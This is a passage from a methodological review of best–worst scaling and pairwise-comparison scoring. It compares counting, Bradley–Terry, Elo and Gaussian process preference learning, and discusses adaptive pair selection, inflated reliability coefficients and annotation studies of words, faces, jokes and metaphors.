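Researchers cite Hollis's work for two different numbers of appearances per item. Gatti, Raveling and colleagues (2024), in *Valence without meaning*, cite 30 as giving nearly the best performance possible. Wang, Brysbaert and Günther (2026), in *Adding volition to word processing*, cite 18 as enough to recover the true scores almost perfectly in simulation. The lower figure matters for a project as large as theirs, because showing each of 82,880 words and expressions 18 times, in sets of six, already required 248,640 sets. Even then, each item appeared with only 90 others, or about one in 920.

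Real judgments can be much noisier than simulated ones. Wang and colleagues asked people how useful each word or expression is to know, in three batches of six appearances per item. Scores from different batches correlated at only 0.57, which implies a reliability of about 0.80 for all 18 appearances. Gatti and colleagues used 30 appearances per word to measure how pleasant 1,500 made-up words sound, and scores from two halves of their participants correlated at 0.59. So a number of appearances that is enough in a simulation may be too few when people judge a vague quality on which they might agree little.

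Hollis (2019), in *The role of number of items per trial in best–worst scaling experiments*, turned to the size of the sets. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, take from it that six items give the best combination of data quality and efficiency. Simple arithmetic suggests why the best size is neither very small nor very large:

| Items in the set | Pairs the answer settles | Share of all pairs in the set | Settled pairs per item shown |
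|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 83% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 9 | 60% | 1.50 |
| 8 | 13 | 46% | 1.63 |

Going from four items to six yields 20% more pairs per item a participant reads. Going from six to eight adds only 8% more and makes the best and worst harder to find.

Market researchers often want scores for each respondent, not just for the whole group. Two designs reduce the burden on respondents when the list is long. A Sparse design shows each person every item about once, while an Express design shows each person a subset of the items several times. For 60 items in sets of five, twelve questions could cover the whole list once or 20 of the items three times. Chrzan and Peitz (2019), in *Best-Worst Scaling with many items*, had the same respondents answer enough questions for both a full design, with at least three views of every item, and one of the two shorter designs.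 The Sparse design reproduced the full design's scores better. This makes sense if tastes differ, since an Express design gives no direct information about a person's opinion of the items they never saw. The full design's scores were themselves estimates, not true scores.

### Counts and fits as comparisons thin out

The accuracy that counting loses on sparse pairs depends on how far apart the true scores are. The table gives approximate correlations between estimated and true scores, calculated for a simple case in which the true scores follow a normal distribution, the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each item gets one vote against each of a few randomly drawn opponents. The Bradley–Terry columns show a best case, in which the estimator is given the opponents' scores and the spread of the true scores.

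| Comparisons per item | Counting, SD of scores 1 | Bradley–Terry at best, SD 1 | Counting, SD of scores 2 | Bradley–Terry at best, SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With fresh random opponents, increasing the number of comparisons from four to eight helps far more than changing the estimator. Bradley–Terry's advantage is larger when the scores are widely spread, because the opponents then differ more.

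A real fit would gain less than this best case. Without a prior, it could do worse than counting, because some scores may be infinite, as happens when an item wins every comparison. An item that beats its opponents 90% of the time has a 35% chance of winning ten comparisons out of ten. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that such cases are frequent in educational assessment, and that maximum likelihood scores can be materially biased when data are sparse. It adds that published studies are often unclear about which penalty they used, if any, so two simulations of "maximum likelihood" may have tested quite different estimators.

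Simulations can also give one estimator more comparisons than another. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry fits with Borda counts when comparisons are limited. For N items, its Bradley–Terry fit uses N/2 randomly chosen pairs in each round. It tests two versions of the Borda count, one with random pairs and one with a round robin. For 100 items, a round robin takes nearly 5,000 comparisons, against 50 for the random pairs, so only the version with random pairs is a fair test of counting.

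The case for a fitted model over counting is clearly stronger when the pairs are not random. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) note that fitted models handle missing pairs well, as well as observers who see different pairs.

### Choosing pairs as the votes come in

Adaptive methods make the pairs deliberately non-random. They estimate the scores after some votes and then choose the next pairs to be as informative as possible. Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid-MST*, start from the Bradley–Terry estimate of each score difference and its standard error. If p is the probability that one item beats the other, the expected information from another vote on the pair is

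U = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how unpredictable a vote is, and E averages over the score differences that are still plausible. The formula subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the difference were known, because a vote cannot reduce that part.

For a pair with an estimated difference of 0 and a standard error of 1, U is about 0.094. If the estimated difference is 3 with the same standard error, U falls to about 0.029, since the result is nearly certain. If the estimated difference is 0 but the standard error is 0.3, U is only about 0.011, because another vote would add little to what earlier votes have established.

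Hybrid-MST starts by always taking the single best pair, which means waiting for each answer before asking the next question. Once the number of votes reaches the number of possible pairs, it switches to batches so that several annotators can work at the same time. Each batch is a minimum spanning tree, chosen to favor informative pairs. Its n − 1 pairs form no loops and link all n items, so every batch keeps the comparison graph connected.

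Li and colleagues chose the switching point by simulation. They drew true scores between 1 and 5 for 10 to 40 items, added normal noise, and reversed between 10% and 40% of the votes. Picking the single best pair generally worked better up to the switching point, and the trees worked better after it, especially when many votes were reversed. In a second simulation, with 60 items and 10% of votes reversed, a rival method, Hodge-active, gave the best rankings when there were few votes. Hybrid-MST recovered the scores best once votes averaged two or three per possible pair. With 60 items, that is at least 118 votes per item, so this advantage does not apply to very sparse data.

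How much well-matched pairs help depends on how widely the items' true scores are spread. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a vote on an evenly matched pair carries about 1.4 times as much information as a vote on a random pair. With a standard deviation of 2, it carries about 2.1 times as much. The actual gain is smaller because the matches are never perfect and because items in different parts of the range are linked only through long chains of comparisons.

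Counting cannot be used with adaptive selection, because win rates move towards 50% as items are compared with others of similar score. Suppose an item with a score of 2 has five comparisons with items at 0, five with items at 1.5, and then twenty with items at 2. Its expected win rates are 88%, 62% and 50%, or 58% overall, compared with about 50% for an average item. Value scoring has the same problem, but Elo does not, because it adjusts for the opponents' ratings. *CurmElo*, a 2021 method for ranking human preferences with Elo, nevertheless matches items at random, because the ratings then settle quickly.

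### Reliability out of nothing

Adaptive selection has a less obvious drawback, first noticed in educational assessment. In adaptive comparative judgment, judges compare pairs of students' work that a program has matched by current estimated quality. Studies of the method reported very high reliability, usually measured by scale separation reliability. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the estimated scores. It is close to 1 when the spread of the estimated scores is much larger than their standard errors.

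Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment tested this coefficient with simulated judgments. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* summarizes his findings that adaptive selection can inflate the coefficient substantially and that even random data can produce values above 0.8.

For example, suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges pick winners at random. Each essay is compared with three random opponents, and the program then puts essays with two or three wins in an upper half and the rest in a lower half. The winner of any one comparison has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the upper half, and the loser has a 3/4 chance of ending up in the lower half. Among comparisons between the halves, the upper essay therefore won nine times as often as the lower one, purely because the program used the same results to assign essays to the halves.

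If each essay then has twenty more comparisons, all within its own half, those comparisons come out about even and provide no evidence against that 90% win rate. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore places the halves about 2.2 apart. With a standard error of about 0.43 per essay, the estimated scale separation reliability is about 0.87, although the true reliability is zero. Choosing all pairs at random would have given an estimate near zero.

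Splitting the votes into two halves afterwards would not expose the error. The upper essays won about 90% of the comparisons between the groups in each half, so both halves would produce much the same ranking. A valid check needs two separate studies, each choosing its own pairs from its own votes.

Pollitt defended the method with simulations in 2015, but he relied on earlier adaptive studies to decide what spread of true scores was realistic. If adaptive selection had inflated the spread in those studies, he had assumed what the simulations were meant to test. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which otherwise praises the method, accepts that Bramley found a problem with its adaptive component.

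Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation in real judgments by running an adaptive and a non-adaptive study. The non-adaptive study had a lower reliability coefficient (0.72), but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures.

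## Annotation studies with many judgments per item

When annotators judge each item many times, best–worst scaling gives more reproducible results than rating scales, and the choice of scoring rule makes little difference. Neither finding proves that the scores are accurate.

### Best–worst answers against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected 64,140 answers in each format. Twenty workers rated each of 3,207 words and short phrases for how positive it was, and ten workers answered each of 6,414 best–worst sets of four. They averaged the ratings and applied the counting rule to the best–worst answers.

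Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling also reached 0.95 with only three answers per term, compared with ten for ratings. The difference in work is smaller than the difference in answers, because each best–worst answer covers four terms. With three answers per term, each term appears 12 times, compared with ten for ratings. Workers made fewer decisions (six picks per term instead of ten ratings) but had slightly more to read.

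Best–worst scaling helped most with phrases that are hard to place on a scale:

| Terms | Best–worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator, such as "never" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the scores from the two formats had a correlation of −0.05. The row covers only 83 phrases, all on the positive side of the scale, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Even so, best–worst scaling gave a fairly repeatable order, while the order from ratings was barely repeatable.

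This experiment tested only the format. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite earlier work in which counting and fitted models gave similar results, but they did not fit a model to the answers they collected, so their figures cannot show whether maximum likelihood would have done better or worse than counting.

A study of faces gave a similar result. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) had 389 people rate the attractiveness of 30 faces and also answer 30 best–worst sets of five. Each person then ordered the faces within six groups of three. In all six groups, people's counting scores predicted their own orderings better than their ratings did. This tests more than repeatability, although ordering three faces is more like picking a best and a worst than like rating. Each face also appeared in five best–worst sets but was rated only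 once.

In two further experiments, people judged the faces twice, at least three days apart. An individual's two sets of scores for distinctiveness correlated at 0.66 under best–worst scaling and 0.53 under ratings. For trustworthiness, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63. The two methods differed little when scores were averaged across people. With eight people judging distinctiveness, the reliability of the average was 0.70 for best–worst scaling and 0.66 for ratings, and with 166 people it was 0.98 for both.

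### Screening the annotators

These results depend on removing careless annotators. The 1,040-word experiment in which five scoring rules did almost equally well shows how much the need for this can vary. University students in a laboratory judged how pleasant the words were and how early people learn them, while workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower judged concreteness and emotional intensity.

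To screen the students, the researchers scored the words from everyone's answers and then checked how often each student's choices agreed with those scores. They set the cutoff at 56.5%, just above the range that guessing would usually produce over 260 sets. The median student agreed 97% of the time, and the researchers removed only three students' answers. A cutoff this close to chance also keeps the answers of people with somewhat unusual opinions, since they will still agree with the consensus on most sets.

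To screen the crowd workers, the researchers mixed in test sets whose plausible answers they had marked, and rejected anyone who gave other answers more than 30% of the time. About 30% of the workers failed. Most workers scored either above 90% or below 60%, so the exact cutoff mattered little.

If the rejected workers would have supplied 30% of the answers and guessed every time, keeping them would roughly double the number of answers needed to detect a small difference between two words (1/0.7² ≈ 2.04). Replacing them would multiply the number by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

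Screening can also affect the scores. In their study of how useful words are to know, Wang and colleagues used five of each participant's 50 sets as checks. One check set contained "ask a question", which everyone knows, and "yataghan", which almost nobody knows. They replaced the 10.7% of participants who did badly on these sets. "Yataghan" got the lowest score, which the researchers note is partly because they had excluded the people who ranked such words highly.

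### Testing scores against recognition times

The 1,040-word experiment also compared the scores with a behavioral measure, the time people take to recognize a string of letters as a word. People tend to recognize words faster if they learned them early. The best–worst scores for age of learning correlated with recognition times at 0.66, compared with 0.59 for ages that people had estimated as numbers in an earlier project. For emotional intensity, the correlations were 0.16 for best–worst scaling and 0.04 for ratings, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for word length, frequency and other known influences. For concreteness and pleasantness, the two formats predicted recognition times about equally well.

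The choice among the five scoring rules changed the share of variance explained by only tenths or hundredths of a percentage point. To separate the effects of the rules and the format, the researchers also turned the older ratings and age estimates into artificial best–worst sets. They drew one real answer for each of four words, ordered the words by those answers, and applied all five rules to the resulting sets. For age of learning, the scores' correlation with recognition times was between 0.565 and 0.570, slightly below the 0.589 that plain averages gave for the same words. The scoring rules therefore cannot explain why best–worst scaling did better. The format is the likely reason, although the two projects also recruited different people.

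The best–worst ages predicted recognition times better than the estimated ages did, but word length may explain part of this advantage. The best–worst ages correlated more strongly with word length (0.50 against 0.44), and long words generally take longer to recognize. If a word's length influences people's judgments of when they learned it, the scores will predict recognition times better but measure age worse. The researchers checked for this bias using school tests that show when children know each word. Across 972 words, the tested ages correlated almost equally with the best–worst ages (0.673) and the numerical estimates (0.668).

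### Counts beside fitted models

Comparing counts with fitted models on the same answers is more useful for choosing an estimator. *Comparing consumer preferences for sustainable dairy activities among countries* (Aizaki and Takeshita, 2023) surveyed 1,030 people in each of five countries. Each respondent saw 11 sets of five dairy-farming activities, such as animal care or cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and picked the most and least important in each set. The sets covered 11 activities in total, with each activity appearing five times and each pair appearing together twice. The counts correlated above 0.99 with the results of three fitted choice models, including maxdiff.

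Close agreement is unsurprising in such a balanced design, but Aizaki and Takeshita used the square root of the ratio of best to worst choices instead of the counting score. This measure can also be close to the fitted results, because it is proportional to exp(s) if people choose an item as best in proportion to exp(s) and as worst in proportion to exp(−s). The researchers compared it with preference shares, which are also proportional to exp(s). The survey had no check for careless answers, but these would have affected both the counts and the models.

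A smaller survey shows where a fitted model can disagree with counts. Cheung, Mayer and colleagues, in *Comparison of statistical analysis methods for object case best-worst scaling*, asked 136 policy makers and researchers what keeps governments from using health technology assessment, which is research on the value of medical treatments. Each person answered 14 sets drawn from a list of 22 barriers. The published rankings give these Spearman correlations with the counts:

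| Fitted model | How it treats differences between people | Correlation with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | Everyone shares one set of scores | 0.99 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Each person has scores, pulled towards the group's | 0.96 |
| Mixed logit | Scores vary around a group average | 0.93 |

Most of the mixed logit's disagreement comes from one barrier, a lack of incentives to adopt cost-effective treatments. It ranked 15th by counts and 16th by multinomial logit but 5th by mixed logit. Opinions varied more about this barrier than about any other. When the researchers sorted respondents into five groups by the similarity of their answers, it ranked 3rd in one group and 21st in another. The large disagreement therefore comes from dropping the assumption that everyone shares the same scores, not from using maximum likelihood instead of counting.

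*Why rate when you could compare?* (Clark, Howard and colleagues, 2018) compared Elo with a Bradley–Terry fit on pairs. In the study, 56 people saw photographs of 82 men, two at a time, and chose which man was stronger. Each photograph appeared in 112 comparisons. Elo scores correlated with the Bradley–Terry scores at 0.95 with the comparisons in their original order, and at more than 0.999 when averaged over 100 random orders. Nearly all the difference therefore came from the order of the comparisons, which contains no information about the men.

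Clark and colleagues had also measured each man's grip strength, so they could check the scores against it. The correlation was 0.45 for Bradley–Terry, 0.44 for averaged Elo and 0.40 for average ratings on a seven-point scale. A single run of Elo gave a correlation between 0.35 and 0.49, depending on the order of the comparisons. A researcher who ran Elo only once could have concluded, by chance, that it was clearly better or clearly worse than Bradley–Terry.

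Some researchers prefer a fitted model for surveys with slightly uneven designs, even when they expect counts to give much the same ranking. *Prescriber’s Preferences for Digital Health Applications in Mental Health Care*, a survey of German doctors and psychotherapists, uses a conditional logit model because this model compares each chosen item only with the others in its set. Small differences between versions of the survey therefore have little effect on the results.

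### Repeating the judgments

The number of judgments needed for a repeatable score depends heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues used value scoring, and their three batches of six appearances per item correlated at only 0.57, for a combined reliability of 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with more data, gives

reliability of k batches = 0.57k / (1 + 0.57(k − 1))

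By this formula, a reliability of 0.90 would take nearly seven batches, or about 41 appearances per item. Each half of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data had 40 appearances per term and reached 0.98. People apparently agree less about which words are useful than about which are positive. The two halves of the sentiment data also contained the same sets. The batches used different sets, so chance differences in which items were compared with each other lowered their correlation.

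Six appearances per item also give coarse scores. Counting would allow only 13 different values for 82,880 items. Value scoring allows more, but Wang and colleagues found that its scores still clustered after six appearances, though much less after 18. Best–worst scaling also did not save time, although they had expected it to. Their 5,526 participants worked for 12 minutes each, or about 1,100 hours in total. They estimated that collecting 12 ratings per item would have taken 1,000 people about an hour each.

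*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) compared best–worst scaling with ranking a whole list. One group ranked ten life values, such as benevolence and power, twice within minutes. Another group answered 11 best–worst sets twice, and the researchers scored these answers by counting. In the balanced design, each value appeared six times and each pair of values appeared together three times.

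The average Kendall's tau between a person's two lists was 0.69 for best–worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. Ranking was least stable in the middle of the list, where the value in sixth place changed 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the value in first place. A ranking forces people to order values that matter equally to them, while counting allows ties. The ten values typically had only about seven different counting scores. The whole session took 8.6 minutes for best–worst scaling and 4.6 minutes for ranking.

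*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 101 existing datasets of pairwise comparisons, most of them from education. The median split-half correlation was 0.79, while the median scale separation reliability was 0.91. Part of the gap arises because each half contains only half the judges; correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88. Adaptive designs inflate the scale separation reliability, which accounts for some of the rest.

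Kinnear and colleagues conclude that collecting ten comparisons per item is generally enough. Each comparison involves two items, so an item appears in 20 comparisons on average. Judgments of personal taste can be an exception. In three datasets on coffee, ice cream and pizza, scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each item had more than 100 comparisons, probably because people like different foods.

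### How a repeatable score can be wrong

An estimated score has three parts: the true score T, a bias B that returns whenever someone repeats the study in the same way, and a random error E that does not. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between two repetitions is

(Var(T) + Var(B)) / (Var(T) + Var(B) + Var(E))

If T and B each have a variance of 1 and E has a variance of 0.05, two repetitions correlate with each other at 0.98, but each correlates with the true scores at only 0.70. More judgments reduce the variance of E but not of B.

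Instructions can create such a bias. Wang and colleagues told participants to mark words they didn't know as least useful. Any two groups who follow this instruction will agree that rare words are among the least useful, whatever they would otherwise have thought. Wang and colleagues accept that the instruction may partly explain why familiarity was the best predictor of their scores, but doubt it is the whole explanation because the relationship also held among very familiar words.

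The estimator can also create a bias. Suppose the true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each item has thousands of votes against each of four randomly drawn opponents. If we split the votes on every pair in half, the counting scores from the two halves correlate almost perfectly with each other. But they correlate with the true scores at only about 0.89, because counting ignores how strong the opponents are, and each item has the same opponents in both halves. The correlation with the true scores is 0.96 with 12 opponents and 0.98 with 24. A Bradley–Terry fit would remove this error.

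For anyone who plans to score by counting, adding new sets is safer than collecting more answers to existing ones, because each term meets more opponents. A term meets at most 12 others with one set per term, and up to 24 with two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded that researchers can do either, because reliability hardly changed when they spread the same number of answers over one, one and a half or two different sets per term. But they split the answers within each set, so both halves contained the same opponents, and their test could not detect errors from an unlucky draw of opponents. Putting different sets in each half would reveal those errors.

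Agreement between estimators, like agreement between halves of the data, does not rule out bias in the answers. Counts and a fitted model can correlate at 0.99 and still share every bias, because both are computed from the same answers.

Liang and colleagues exposed one such bias by changing the wording. Some participants saw a value's name the first time (such as "hedonism") and a description of it the second time (such as "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent"). Under best–worst scaling, the average tau between a person's two lists was 0.82 when the wording stayed the same and 0.41 when it changed. A study that used only one wording would have found the higher figure and would not have shown how much the order depended on the wording.

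## Annotation experiments with most of the judgments removed

Few projects can pay for dozens of judgments per item. Simpson and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller budget by discarding most of the votes on a set of jokes and a set of metaphors, then checking how well two estimators recovered the full rankings. With few votes left, counting did much worse than Gaussian process preference learning (GPPL), a probability model that also uses the wording of each text. But GPPL differs from counting in several ways at once, and the full rankings were themselves produced by counting.

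### Gaussian process preference learning

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced GPPL in 2005. It starts from the Thurstone–Mosteller model, but an item's score is a function f of its features instead of a free number. For a joke, the main features are the average of its words' embeddings, which are lists of 300 numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, fix the size of the noise so that

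P(a beats b) = Φ(f(a) − f(b))

The prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the scores of any group of texts follow a joint normal distribution before anyone votes. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between two texts' scores from the distance d between their features. In its simplest form, a common kernel that Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, describe gives a correlation of

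exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length-scale. Texts one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and texts two length-scales apart have one of 0.14. Similar texts therefore get similar scores unless the votes indicate otherwise.

Suppose jokes A and B are unrelated, both scores have a prior variance of 1, and A beats B in a single vote. Given the prior and this vote, the expected scores are 0.46 for A and −0.46 for B. A third joke, C, whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and none with B's, gets 0.37 although nobody has voted on it. Under the model, C has a 70% chance of beating B, compared with 73% for A if they were compared again and 61% for a joke unrelated to either. Counting would give A and B the most extreme scores possible and C no score, while maximum likelihood without a prior would place A and B infinitely far apart.

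GPPL also estimates a posterior distribution over the scores instead of a single best fit. If the score difference between two texts has posterior mean m and variance V, the predicted probability of a win is Φ(m/√(1 + V)). A mean difference of 1 gives 84% if the scores are known exactly, but only 69% if V is 3. The exact posterior is not normal, so Simpson and Gurevych approximate it with a normal distribution that they refine step by step.

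The exact method's computation grows with the cube of the number of texts, because it works with the covariance of every pair. For 4,030 jokes, the covariance table has 16 million numbers. Simpson and Gurevych group the texts by their features and use the centers of 500 groups as inducing points. They estimate scores at these points and use the kernel to calculate each text's score from them. This shrinks the table to 250,000 numbers and cuts the computation in the heaviest step by a factor of about 500. Processing the votes in small random batches also keeps memory use fixed as the number of votes grows. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, first used this version to rank arguments. Running it on the jokes still took about two and a half hours on a 24-core cluster, whereas counting needs only one pass through the votes.

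### The jokes and the metaphors

The 4,030 texts in the humour dataset average 11 words. Most are puns and other jokes, and 632 are proverbs and aphorisms. Simpson and colleagues paired each text with 14 random others, which made 28,210 pairs. They had five crowd workers judge each pair, for 141,050 judgments.

The metaphor dataset has 15,181 words used metaphorically, each shown in its sentence. Annotators saw them in sets of four and picked the most novel and the most conventional in each set. To obtain pairs, Simpson and colleagues kept only one comparison from each answer, the most novel metaphor against the most conventional. This left 65,323 different pairs with a reported average of 1.55 votes each. That average implies about 101,000 votes, but the six sets per metaphor and three answers per set that the paper describes would yield only about 68,000.

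Keeping only the extremes from each answer discards four of its five comparisons. It also removes the evidence that a metaphor was unremarkable. Suppose annotators saw a metaphor 18 times, picked it as most novel twice and never picked it as most conventional. Its counting score from the full answers is 2/18, or 0.11. In the extracted pairs it wins two out of two, so its score is 1. A fitted model has the same problem, because a metaphor appears in these pairs only when annotators picked it as an extreme.

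### Agreement before any thinning

Simpson and colleagues first gave GPPL all the votes but no text features. Without features, GPPL has no measure of similarity between texts, so it is essentially a Thurstone–Mosteller fit with the same normal prior on every score. The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the counting ranking was 0.917 for the jokes and 0.736 for the metaphors. Ties explained part of the difference between the rankings for the jokes, since the correlation rose to 0.951 when the researchers kept only one text from each group with the same counting score. Removing ties made almost no difference for the metaphors.

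The lower agreement on metaphors has at least two likely causes. Simpson and colleagues point out that most of the metaphors were conventional, so annotators rarely picked any particular one as the most conventional, and each appeared in few pairs. The reference scores for metaphors also came from the complete best–worst answers, while GPPL received only the extracted pairs, so some of the disagreement comes from the difference in data rather than the choice of estimator.

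The researchers also checked whether the strength of a text's opponents explained the difference between its GPPL and counting ranks. For each text, they added up the GPPL ranks of the texts that beat it and subtracted the ranks of the texts it beat. The result correlated with the difference between the two ranks at 0.21 for the jokes and 0.22 for the metaphors. This is consistent with the theory but accounts for only about 5% of the variance. The measure is also rough, because it depends on how many comparisons a text won as well as on which texts it was compared with.

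### With 5% to 66% of the votes

For the thinning experiment, Simpson and colleagues drew 60% of the texts at random and used only votes comparing two of these texts. They then kept 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% or 66% of these votes, either by picking individual votes at random or by picking pairs at random and keeping every vote on them.

With 5% of the votes left, there are roughly 2,500 pairwise votes for about 2,400 jokes, so the average joke appears in two. About 13% of the jokes have no votes if the votes are picked individually, compared with about 65% if whole pairs are picked.

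GPPL ranked these texts much better than counting did when votes were scarce, especially the metaphors. For the jokes, counting caught up with GPPL as the number of individually picked votes grew. When the researchers picked whole pairs, GPPL again started ahead, but counting overtook it.

GPPL could also rank texts that nobody had compared. Using all the votes on the 60% sample and only word embeddings as features, its correlation with the reference ranking on new texts was 0.53 for jokes and 0.55 for metaphors. The best combination of features, which added the frequencies of words and word pairs, raised both correlations to 0.56.

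### A reference ranking made by counting

A reference ranking made by counting can reverse the result of such a comparison. Suppose the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each item has five votes against each of 14 random opponents. A researcher counts all the votes to make reference scores, then keeps one vote per pair and tests the estimators on the remaining votes. The table shows approximate correlations. As in the earlier simulations, the Bradley–Terry row is a best case because the estimator knows the opponents' scores.

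| Scores | Correlation with the true scores | Correlation with the reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, one vote per pair | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Bradley–Terry at best, one vote per pair | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The true scores themselves | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Counting agrees with the reference better than Bradley–Terry does, even though Bradley–Terry's estimates are closer to the true scores. An item that drew weak opponents gets too high a counting score in both the reference and the thinned data, and this shared error raises counting's agreement with the reference. Even the true scores would reach only 0.93 when compared with the reference.

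On the jokes, GPPL beat counting on sparse data even though the reference favored counting, so that finding is fairly secure. The finding that counting matched or beat GPPL as votes accumulated is much weaker, because the reference's bias alone could have produced it.

Simpson and colleagues had checked the reference by counting only some of the votes on each pair. One vote per pair gave a correlation of 0.81 with the full counting scores, two gave 0.92 and four gave 0.99. They concluded that five votes were more than enough. But every text kept the same 14 opponents, so this test, like the one on the sentiment data, did not measure the error that comes from which opponents each text drew.

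One check in the paper used labels that did not depend on the votes. Earlier researchers had marked each text as a pun or not, and a funniness ranking should usually place puns higher. Both methods ranked a random pun above a random non-pun 80% of the time. However, this comparison used all the votes, and theory predicts little difference between the methods in that case. Repeating it on the thinned votes would have been more informative.

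### Prior, text or likelihood?

GPPL corrects for opponents' strength, as maximum likelihood does, but it also has a prior and uses features of the text. When 65% of the jokes have no votes, only the text can help to rank those jokes, so GPPL's advantage there must come largely from the features. Its success on sparse data therefore does not show that maximum likelihood beats counting.

Other studies test these parts separately, mostly in simulations. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, a Bradley–Terry fit without features recovered the true scores better than counting from about 550 random pairs of 100 items, or 11 comparisons per item. Counting all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96 with the true scores. The choice of pairs mattered a great deal, since counting complete round robins beat Bradley–Terry fits to the same number of random pairs until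 the total reached about 20,000 comparisons.

The effect of the prior depends on its form. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* tests four penalties on simulated assessments with 100 items and 20 comparisons per item. The first moves extreme win totals slightly inwards, so that 20 wins out of 20 count as 19.7. The second adds a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an average dummy item. The third adds a tiny number of imaginary wins and losses between every pair of items, and the fourth is a general correction for bias. All four substantially reduced the error when pairs were random, but only the third did so when the program matched items with similar records.

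Thinking of a prior as imaginary votes also shows how strong it is. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives each item ρ wins and ρ losses against a phantom player with a score of 0. For scores near zero, this has the same effect as subtracting ρ/4 times the squared score from the log-likelihood. A standard normal prior subtracts half the squared score, so it is worth about two wins and two losses and outweighs the data for a joke with only two real votes.

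Researchers can also set the prior's strength by deciding how likely an item should be to win again after beating another item once. Glickman's other method adds δ wins in each direction to every pair of items. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, the predicted chance of another win is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). An analyst who considers 75% reasonable would set δ to 0.5.

Glickman also describes choosing the strength by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to some of the votes and measuring how well it predicts the rest, but warns that very small datasets may have too few votes for a reliable choice. Cross-validation could also compare the two estimators without a reference ranking made by either of them, if the analyst first converts the counting scores into probabilities.

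*The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) isolates the benefit of linking similar items. It estimates how deprived different areas of Dar es Salaam are, using a prior under which neighboring areas have similar scores. In simulations with few comparisons, this linked model had a smaller error than a standard Bradley–Terry model, and with many comparisons the two performed almost equally. However, the simulation drew its true scores from the same prior that the linked model used, which is the most favorable case for it. Linking items by their wording may help less with jokes, since jokes with similar words need not be equally funny.

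None of these studies compares plain counts, an unpenalized Bradley–Terry fit and a regularized fit on the same reduced set of human votes, so it remains unknown how much of GPPL's advantage came from the likelihood, the prior or the text.

### Many pairs once, or fewer pairs repeatedly

Simpson and colleagues also found that votes picked individually were generally more useful than the same number of votes concentrated on fewer pairs. This held for counting and, when data were sparse, for GPPL on new texts. The variance formula given earlier predicts this for counting. For GPPL, spreading the votes over more pairs covers a wider range of texts.

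*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) tested the same choice with a regularized Bradley–Terry model on 20 topics of 32 arguments each. Crowd workers had judged every pair within a topic five times, for 2,480 votes per topic. The researchers arranged the arguments in groups around a circle and compared each one only with members of its own group and the two neighboring groups, so smaller groups gave fewer pairs. The last column is the correlation between the model's scores from these pairs and its scores from all the votes.

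| Different pairs | Votes on each | Total votes | Correlation with the full fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 1 | 368 | 0.92 |
| 176 | 2 | 352 | 0.91 |
| 80 | 4 | 320 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 0.88 |
| 176 | 1 | 176 | 0.82 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 0.67 |

The totals follow from Gienapp and colleagues' formula for the number of pairs. Their table lists slightly higher totals for the repeated designs, including 368 for both 176 pairs judged twice and 80 pairs judged four times. The conclusion holds either way, since 400 votes on 80 pairs gave a worse ranking than 368 votes on 368 pairs. Judging fewer pairs twice each reduced accuracy a little, but judging 80 pairs four or five times each reduced it a lot.

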